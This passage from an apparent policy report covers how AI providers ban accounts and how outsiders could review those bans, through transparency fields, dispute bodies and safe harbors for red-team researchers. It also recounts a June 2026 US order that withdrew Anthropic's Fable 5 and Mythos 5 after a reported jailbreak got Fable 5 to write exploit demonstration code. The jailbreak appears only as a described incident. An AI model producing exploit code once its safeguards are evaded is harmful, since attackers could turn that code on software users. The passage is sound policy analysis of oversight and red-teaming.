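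### What a useful report would contain

To detect arbitrary bans, outsiders need to see whether bans follow the published rules and whether similar users get similar treatment. The EU template is a reasonable starting point. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) lists the template's files, which include separate tables for appeals, automated tools, moderation staff and user numbers. The following list adapts the idea to AI providers.

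| Field | What it could reveal | Value to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | Whether the ban rate has risen, or only the number of users | Almost none |
| Bans by reason, with fake accounts separate | How many bans have nothing to do with misuse | Little, if the categories are broad |
| Bans by product and type of customer | Whether paying users or businesses suffer more mistakes | Little |
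| Bans and overturn rates by country | Possible discrimination | Some, where the numbers are small |
| Identity checks by result and country of the document | Whether some passports fail unusually often | Some |
| Bans made by software alone | Whether people really review decisions | Little |
| Appeals granted, refused, repeated and unanswered | Whether the appeals process works | Almost none |
| Time from appeal to answer, including the slowest tenth | Neglected appeals | Almost none |
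| Bans reversed without an appeal | Faulty rules that the provider found itself | Little, after a delay |
| Share of a random sample of bans that were wrong | The real rate of wrongful bans | Almost none |
| Time from first violation to ban | How quickly the provider stops misuse | A lot |
| Share of violators missed, by type of misuse | Gaps in detection | A lot |

A provider should keep the last two fields out of a public report, and readers don't need them to find out whether innocent people lose their accounts. A reseller that learned that a typical account survives for nine days could move its customers to a new account on the eighth day. Knowing that the provider misses 60% of frauds but only 5% of attempts to write malware would be useful to someone planning a fraud. Safety researchers have good reasons to want the same information, so a provider could give it to a regulator or an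 auditor in confidence.

Whether to publish the two nationality fields is harder to decide. They could help settle whether Anthropic treats Russian passports differently. If, among people living in Georgia, 95% of French citizens passed the identity check but only 10% of Russian citizens did, Anthropic would need to explain the gap, though it might have an innocent cause. But a forger could use the same table to choose which country's passport to imitate. Anthropic could reduce this risk by grouping countries into those it serves and those it doesn't, and by delaying publication by some months.

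Combining fields in one table can also help evaders. For example, a table that showed no bans for malicious code in Estonian might suggest that the classifier works poorly in that language. Evaders can learn very little from separate tables of bans by country and bans by reason, so a provider can publish those instead and merge any group with fewer than, say, 100 bans.

Publishing the other fields would take staff time and cause providers some embarrassment, but it would reveal hardly anything sensitive. A fraud ring can't do much by knowing that the slowest tenth of appeals take five weeks. Amy's father could have used that figure to decide whether to wait or move his work elsewhere.

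Totals are much less useful for cutoffs of whole organisations. Belo's accounts made up about 0.0005% of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, and a case like Windsurf's would be just as hard to spot in a total. A provider could list such cases individually without naming the customer. Each entry would give the date, the approximate number of people affected, the clause or commercial reason, the length of notice and the result of any appeal. Other startups would know what to expect if they saw three entries marked "acquired by a competitor" with five days' notice. The provider could hold back an entry about suspected misuse until its investigation ended.

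All these fields depend on the provider counting honestly and carefully. Social media companies have struggled to do this even with a legal duty and a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first harmonised reports from eight large platforms and found problems with all of them. X typically took about 31 days to send a decision to the EU's public database, and TikTok sent none on 36 days of the half-year. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

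The researchers could spot contradictions partly because the platforms have to report twice, as totals and as individual statements of reasons. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues cite had found that X, Facebook and Instagram described much of their moderation as fully automated in one record but not in the other. Outsiders have no second record to compare with Anthropic's worldwide ban figures.

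## Review by outsiders

An outsider with access to Anthropic's files could check its ban figures and see whether the company had treated a particular user fairly. External review, meaning review by a body the provider does not control, can take five main forms.

| Reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Whether the decision binds | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel, such as Meta's Oversight Board | The company, through a trust | What the company sends, plus statements from people involved | Yes for single posts, no for policy advice | Months |
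| EU out-of-court dispute body | Mostly the platform | The user's account and whatever the platform supplies | No | Two weeks to three months |
| Auditor who samples decisions | Usually the company | The sampled files, if a law or contract gives access | No, but a bad report may alert a regulator | Typically once a year |
| Regulator | Taxpayers, sometimes with industry fees | Documents it orders the company to produce | Yes, unless a court overturns it | Months or years |
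| Court | The parties and taxpayers | Evidence from both sides, including records it orders them to hand over | Yes | Days for an emergency order, often years for a judgment |

Courts have the strongest powers and can act fast. In Doe v. OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over chat logs four days after Doe sued. But Doe had a law firm, and few people would hire one to dispute the loss of a monthly subscription. Regulators can also demand documents, though a company may contest the demand, as OpenAI has in British Columbia. Most banned users could realistically turn only to a panel or a dispute body, and both depend on the company for evidence.

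### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known panel is the Oversight Board (2026), a group of 20 experts who review decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it does not have to adopt them. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

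Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already paid in. Board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) relays reports that the funding may stop after that. The trust prevents Meta from punishing the Board for past rulings by withdrawing existing funds, but Board members still have a reason to worry about future funding.

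The Oversight Board ruled on a disabled account for the first time in June 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2026) upheld Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the user's posts had shown a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on those posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew and the posts went through two rounds of internal review.

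The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta handles accounts in general. Instagram had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and closing an account permanently, so the Board suggested making accounts read-only for a set period. For the same 30-day restriction, one Meta page gave a threshold of five strikes and another gave ten. The Board also said that Meta should tell users which rule they broke, whether software made the decision and whether a government had asked for it. It did not consider an appeal effective if it runs the same automated check again.

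These were guiding principles for the industry. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, so Meta didn't have to respond to any. The Board took the case on 20 January, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), and ruled more than four months later.

More importantly, users can't bring such cases themselves, because the Board has no authority to hear their appeals over disabled accounts. It still received more than 750 public comments on this case, mostly from people who said Meta had banned them unfairly or without a reason they understood. Meta referred the June case, and the banned user gave no statement. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces the next case, which Meta also referred. It concerns an account with a Romanian fascist group's leaders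 in its profile picture, and the owner had not appealed to Meta. Both cases raise hard questions, but a company that chooses which bans outsiders examine is unlikely to choose its most embarrassing mistakes.

In October 2026, it emerged that Meta had wrongly removed the "No Kings" account, run by American political activists, before the midterm elections. In a non-binding public statement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error.

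By the Oversight Board's fifth anniversary, no other social media company had set up similar oversight. The Board also conceded in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that it never gets as much access as it would like. In 2026 it suggested that AI companies could use its expertise, but none had publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

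### How the EU's dispute bodies have performed

Users in the EU can start a case themselves. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six social media services, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were within its scope and contained enough information. It made more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

In 72% of those decisions, the Centre never saw the content in dispute. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. This keeps the platform from winning by staying silent, but the platform loses little, since it doesn't have to follow the decision.

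Most of these default decisions concerned account suspensions, which quickly became the Centre's largest category after it began accepting them in June 2025. Users submitted more than 14,000 of these disputes. Over 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre could review fewer than 150 of those, or under 3%. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, while others sent only the text of the user's profile. Some argued that the law doesn't cover bans for repeated violations, which the Centre disputes.

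The process can work when a platform cooperates. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the Centre found that the user's post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok reported that it had followed the decision.

Nine dispute bodies now operate in eight EU countries. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the five that had published reports. Eder and Russo work for one of the five, User Rights in Berlin, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software. All of them therefore have an interest in the system's success, although the figures they report are not especially flattering.

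User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those where it examined the legal merits. In disputes over restricted content, 66% of its decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of these favored the user. The 84.4% figure therefore partly reflects how often platforms failed to send evidence. Users also choose which body to approach while platforms pay, so a body may attract more cases if it has a reputation for siding with users.

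Whether a user benefits from winning depends heavily on the company. At TikTok, the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, including those where User Rights agreed with the platform. At Meta, the figure was about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta. The types of dispute may differ, but the law and the reviewers were the same, so much of the gap probably comes from how willing each company is to cooperate.

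Before ruling on a case, User Rights forwards the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. This step settled 35.8% of its completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. The step needs very little evidence, so an AI provider could accept it without showing any conversations to an outsider. It would help most with careless mistakes that the provider would notice on a second look.

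The dispute bodies also turn away some of the people who most need help. Appeals Centre Europe excludes hacked accounts and anything involving child sexual abuse material. The Hungarian body has rejected cases about accounts suspended after a hack because it could not identify a separate decision to contest. If similar bodies covered AI providers, a customer whose API key was stolen might have no outside body to appeal to.

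### A safe harbor for researchers

The clearest proposal for external review of AI accounts is for researchers who test models for dangerous flaws. They often have to break a usage policy, since asking a model to help build a weapon may be the only way to learn whether it will. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research.

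Longpre and colleagues withhold most details of the suspensions to protect the suspended researchers, so outsiders can't tell how many were unfair. Their main named example is an artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney suspended the artist repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

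They asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also try not to penalise their accounts. The technical part would work as follows:

1. The researcher registers in advance, giving a name, API key, institution, timeline and the forbidden topics the work will touch.
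2. If the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration. If there is none, the company may suspend the account.
3. If there is one, staff check that the institution is a recognised one, that the violations fit the plan, and that the researcher has not broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without first reporting it.
4. If the company still has concerns, it may suspend the account and send its reasons to the researcher's institution or supervisor.
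5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, under published criteria and a deadline such as 30 days.

This would hardly slow providers down, because they could still suspend an account before any appeal. Registration also makes the appeal easier to judge, because anyone caught asking for malware can claim to be a researcher, but a research plan filed a month earlier is much harder to invent.

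Requiring a recognised institution would keep out many impostors, but it could also exclude the artist who exposed Midjourney. Researchers who suspect a company of wrongdoing might not want to tell it their plans. A thief who stole a registered key could use the owner's plan as cover, so providers would still need to watch these accounts for unusual activity.

As an alternative, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits, instead of the company, approve researchers and answer for any misuse of their keys. They acknowledged that a company might still accept only a few partners and shut out its critics. They also wanted more evidence on whether such protections would increase misuse.

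### What providers have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced testers to apply to look for ways around the company's safeguards. Researchers Anthropic invites have permission for that task, but the program doesn't help anyone investigating a subject the company would prefer to avoid.

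Both companies have gone further with vetted access, which loosens safeguards for users who prove who they are and what they do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Members of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* must still follow its usage policies. OpenAI's newer *Request Daybreak Access* form asks for identification and a professional purpose, and applicants must agree to answer further questions even after OpenAI admits them.

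For biology, OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower and admits only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also describes access for vetted partners building defences against biological threats. A graduate student with a good idea but no institutional contract would struggle to get into the narrower programmes.

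Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security. Anthropic aims to answer those applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

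The application resembles the registration that Longpre and colleagues proposed. It probably prevents some wrongful bans, since Anthropic knows in advance that a verified penetration tester will ask about break-ins. But Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Longpre and colleagues objected to similar wording in 2024, when Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and add evidence, but Anthropic makes that decision too. Providers have therefore been much more willing to adopt advance registration than impartial appeals.

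### Why AI accounts are harder to review

A conversation with a chatbot is often private, whereas a Facebook post usually had an audience before Facebook removed it. The conversation may contain medical worries, a client's secrets or details about other people. The banned user can agree to let a reviewer read it, but can't consent for an ex-partner or patient it mentions. The provider could protect privacy by sending only the passages it relied on, but it would then be choosing the evidence, and a line about poison reads very differently without the three chapters of a detective novel that came before it. It would be fairer to let the user add surrounding passages from the provider's stored copy, which the user could not alter.

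Some bans also rest on weeks of activity. Appeals Centre Europe asks platforms only for the last piece of content that led to a suspension, which they usually don't provide. A reviewer who examined only the last prompt from the Bangladeshi news operation might have seen a harmless request to shorten a headline.

Hazardous material is a bigger problem. To decide whether a virologist's questions were legitimate, a reviewer might have to read a workable method for making a virus more dangerous, and every extra copy could leak. The law generally restricts who may possess child sexual abuse images, even as evidence. Excluding such cases from outside review is understandable, but it leaves people without outside help against one of the most damaging accusations a company can make. Many commenters on the Oversight Board's June case said that Meta had wrongly made that accusation against them.

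A member of a fraud ring could also file an appeal just to learn which signal the provider had used to detect the ring.

The number of cases should be manageable. Anthropic refused about 356,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of its bans. If 5% of the people it refused went to an outside body, that body would receive 17,800 cases in six months, about as many as Appeals Centre Europe received in nine. At two hours each, they would require roughly 35 to 40 full-time reviewers, which a company of Anthropic's size could afford. Fraud rings might file thousands of hopeless cases. A small deposit, refunded to users who win, would discourage them, but it would also put off some honest people.

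### Random samples

An auditor can check a system without hearing every complaint. The auditor would draw cases at random from the provider's complete log, read the files on the provider's premises so that dangerous material and detection methods stay there, and publish only the results. If an auditor examined 300 refused appeals and found no mistakes, the true share of wrong refusals would very probably be below 1%.

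A simple random sample is likely to miss rare but serious errors. If an auditor had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's bans from the first half of 2026, the chance of including any of Belo's accounts would have been about 1 in 200. The auditor should therefore divide the bans into groups first. Suppose that 10 million of the bans were of fake accounts and 1.4 million were of ordinary accounts, and that 40% of the bans on ordinary accounts were wrong. A sample of 1,000 from the whole log would contain only about 120 ordinary accounts, and would measure their error rate to within about nine percentage points. Sampling 500 from each group would reduce that margin to about four points. The auditor could also examine every case in which a whole organisation was cut off.

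Sampling has other weaknesses. A provider could leave embarrassing cases out of the log, so the auditor would need to compare it with billing records or user complaints. An auditor the provider hires and can replace may be reluctant to publish a harsh report. An audit restores access only for the few people in the sample, unless the provider has to correct every case that shares the same fault.

### Review only for high-stakes cutoffs

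Reviewers of individual cases could concentrate on the most damaging cutoffs. These might include those that affect a whole organisation, involve a report to the police or an accusation of a serious crime, or take away an account that someone can show they need for work. With fewer cases, reviewers would have time to read the files properly.

However, someone has to decide which cases qualify. A provider could classify an awkward case as routine, while nearly all users would say the stakes are high. The outside body could instead make a quick first assessment based on simple evidence, such as invoices or a letter from an employer. This would still leave out people whose loss is real but hard to document, like a disabled user who relies on a chatbot to write messages.

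Speed also matters more in these cases. A review that took 65 days, the Appeals Centre's average, would have come too late to help Belo. An outside reviewer would need the power to order temporary measures within a day or two, such as read-only access or a restored account with stricter filters. A provider could reasonably refuse if it showed the reviewer specific evidence of an attack.

### Sealed evidence and cleared reviewers

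If detection methods must stay secret, the provider could give the user a summary and the reviewer a sealed file, similar to the EU's arrangement for trade secrets. A summary such as "Your account shared a payment card with accounts we banned for fraud" lets an innocent user explain the match, perhaps by saying that the family shares a card, without revealing which accounts were banned or how many.

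The weakness of outside review is that evidence the user can't see might go unchallenged. A reviewer who hears only the provider's explanation of a secret signal may believe it. One partial remedy is to appoint an advocate who can read the whole file and argue for the user, but can't pass on its contents. The advocate could ask how often the signal is wrong, but couldn't ask the user whether they stayed at a particular hotel in March without revealing part of the secret.

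For weapons and serious cyber cases, reviewers would also need expertise and security vetting. They could read the file in a secure room at the provider, without phones or permission to make copies, and publish a decision that left out the scientific details. Few people are qualified to judge both a virology protocol and a claim of good faith. Many of them work for AI companies or government laboratories, or on research that providers fund, so reviewers would have to decline cases where they had a conflict of interest.

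If the reviewers need a security clearance, a government also decides who can serve, and it can remove a reviewer by withdrawing the clearance. That may be acceptable in a dispute between a provider and a scientist, where the government has no stake in the result. It would be much less acceptable if the government had asked for the cutoff.

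## Cutoffs ordered by governments

In June 2026 the US government did order a cutoff, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn two models from everyone who used them.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

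On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it from then on to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Americans lost the models too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Some later accounts wrongly described the cutoff as Anthropic's own choice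 to leave Europe.

Americans lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Business customers made the problem harder, since a software firm in Ohio might employ an Indian engineer on a work visa or sell a product that sends requests to Claude automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for every such connection.

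Anthropic's other models still worked, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The same order would probably have done far more damage a year later.

### The "is informed" letter

Export controls are rules on what companies may send abroad. Commerce usually publishes such rules, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it keeps them private. Keeping a letter private makes some sense when it concerns one suspicious buyer. The June letter also went to one company, but it affected a product that Anthropic said it had deployed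 to hundreds of millions of people.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called its legal basis "novel and uncertain". Lutnick had cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. He did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve, and Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, two of the countries the regulation covers.

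More basically, using a hosted model may not count as an export at all. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could still argue that a foreign laboratory might extract part of the technology by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument, because the regulations exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

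Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority more plausible. An individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for building software for cyberattacks, for example. That argument supports a control on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop those answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which they had not traditionally covered.

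### Two accounts of the same day

Anthropic published its account that night in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

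David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), Sacks expressed surprise that a company known for caution had turned down what he called a "reasonable safety request".

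The accounts also differ on timing. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and supplied no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly true if the early calls were about the jailbreak in general and the ultimatum came later, but outsiders can't tell without a written record.

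The evidence that has emerged since supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was, but most of it comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion, but Anthropic had shown her the report. Amazon had a financial stake in Anthropic's success, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, which gave it a reason to play down the problem.

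Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, relayed a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said that officials never raised it. If officials had such evidence, they withheld what Anthropic most needed to know, since the company could have searched its own logs for the group.

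### How access came back

Officials gave different reasons for the order, which implied different conditions for ending it. Sacks said the ball was in Anthropic's court, meaning that it should fix the jailbreak. But an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Unlike the jailbreak, the government's security was largely outside Anthropic's control.

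On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5, which has more safeguards, began to return the next day, after Mythos 5 had already come back for the customers the government had approved.

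By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first measure.

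Nobody outside the talks knows which of these steps satisfied Lutnick. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that his letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" without elaborating. Some of the promises, like computing power for research, had little to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic presented them as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. It may have wanted to make some of them anyway, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its best product was offline.

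### How the procedure measured up

| Part of due process | Anthropic | Its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Some hours at most, and 90 minutes by its own source's account | None |
| Reasons | A list of laws in the letter, and some evidence by word of mouth | Whatever Anthropic and the press published |
| Chance to answer | Calls before the letter and more than two weeks of talks after it | None, short of suing |
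| Impartial decider | None, since Commerce imposed the controls and decided when to lift them | None |
| Review | No court ruling, because Anthropic negotiated | One customer sued a week before the controls ended |

Anthropic was able to respond to the order, and its response helped get its models back in 18 days. It had daily meetings with the government, which a smaller company might not have got. The policy group LawAI took no position on whether the order was wise, but considered the lack of due process a serious problem either way. Under the mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1981, an emergency order lapsed after 30 days without a hearing. Lutnick's order was to last "until further notice", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

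Customers fared much worse. Unlike most banned users, they could invoke the Constitution, because the government had caused the cutoff, but they would face a difficult precedent. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a model's users.

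Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and it argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer has any effect, although they sometimes make an exception for short-lived measures that the same party is likely to face again. A government can therefore often avoid a ruling by lifting the order quickly.

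Four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for the kind of explanation a court might have demanded. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, contains 12 questions, including what evidence the department had, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, when it first told Anthropic of its concerns, and who would decide whether access could be restored.

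### What a fair emergency procedure would contain

A government needs to be able to stop a dangerous model within hours. It can't leave the decision to the provider, which loses money by withdrawing a product and is no more impartial about the danger than Commerce was. A fair procedure would therefore let officials act first, but make them justify the order soon afterwards. It might work as follows:

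1. **Trigger.** A law defines the danger, for example a jailbreak that gives attackers a serious capability they couldn't get from other available models.
2. **Reasons.** Officials give the provider written reasons with the order, or within a day if lives are at risk. If the evidence is secret, they show it under seal to a few of the provider's staff.
3. **Narrow measures.** Officials first consider blocking one kind of request or limiting access to vetted users. They order a full withdrawal only if they can explain why these wouldn't be enough.
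4. **Time limit.** The order lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it.
5. **Court review.** The provider can ask for a hearing within days. A lawyer with access to the sealed file speaks for customers.
6. **Restoration.** Officials publish what the provider has to do to get the model back, leaving out technical details that would help attackers.

Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, proposes several of these steps, including written notice, fixed timelines, an appeal and measures short of a full cutoff. She bases her proposal on how software companies already handle security flaws. Someone reports the flaw in confidence, the company gets a set period to repair it, and officials escalate only if the repair fails. She argues that the return of Mythos 5 to vetted users proves that a narrower option existed. Her argument is persuasive for Mythos 5,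 which had few users to begin with. For Fable 5, the obvious narrower option was to block the reported technique while Anthropic worked on a permanent repair, though a filter built in haste might have missed close variants.

The 14-day limit comes from American federal courts, where an emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under this limit, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June, the day it cleared Mythos 5 for its first customers. A company could try to delay until the order expired, but a judge who saw evidence of a real danger could extend it.

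It is harder to define when officials may order a cutoff. Maldonado wants them to show that the dangerous capability isn't already available elsewhere, because otherwise a withdrawal mainly pushes users towards models that no American authority can switch off. But if ten models share the capability, each provider could point to the other nine, and officials could never restrict any of them. The law could instead require officials to treat comparable models alike. Commerce would then have had to restrict the other models that produced the same demonstration or explain what made Fable 5 different.

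Judicial review may also be weaker than it looks. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and few could assess exploit code. Congress has exempted decisions under the export control statute from the general law that lets courts review federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Even deferential review would have some value, because Lutnick would have had to put in writing what officials had told Anthropic by phone, and a judge could have asked whether the order was about a jailbreak or about the government's own defences.

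### Proposals since June

Congress and the states have since produced several proposals for emergency powers. In July, Ted Lieu, who had signed the letter to Commerce, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle a model, limit access, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would generally cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. Its range of measures improves on the June order, but a company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Keeping a model running for ten days while waiting for a judge could therefore cost it up to $200 million. A right to challenge the order would be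 of little use unless the hearing came quickly or the penalties stopped while the court considered the case.

A Senate draft from September would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, California's governor recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that both November proposals leave officials to judge when an emergency exists. Neither had become law by 23 November, so a provider that now received a letter like Lutnick's would have little more protection than Anthropic had in June.

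### Promises to resist an order

Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because they can't vote out the government that cuts them off. After the June order, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it.

Microsoft had tried to address this worry in April 2025, when its president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would promptly contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. Microsoft said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could run the services if it lost in court.

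A promise like this gives customers a company with money, lawyers and a copy of the order to argue their case. But it doesn't keep the service running, since a company normally has to obey an order while challenging it. It's also unclear whether the promise would have covered the June order, which stopped two models but not cloud services in general. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and its customers got Fable 5 back sooner than they would have through most lawsuits. But no court ruled on whether the order was legal, so Commerce could issue another one on the same basis.

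A backup like the Swiss one would be difficult to set up for an AI model. Anthropic would have to store the model's weights abroad, and Rozenshtein considers weights the part of a model best suited to export controls. The US government could forbid that transfer much more easily than a chat. A copy abroad would also give thieves another target. European customers who want protection from an American order would probably do better to keep a second supplier outside the United States or run an open model.

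### When a provider might cut off a government

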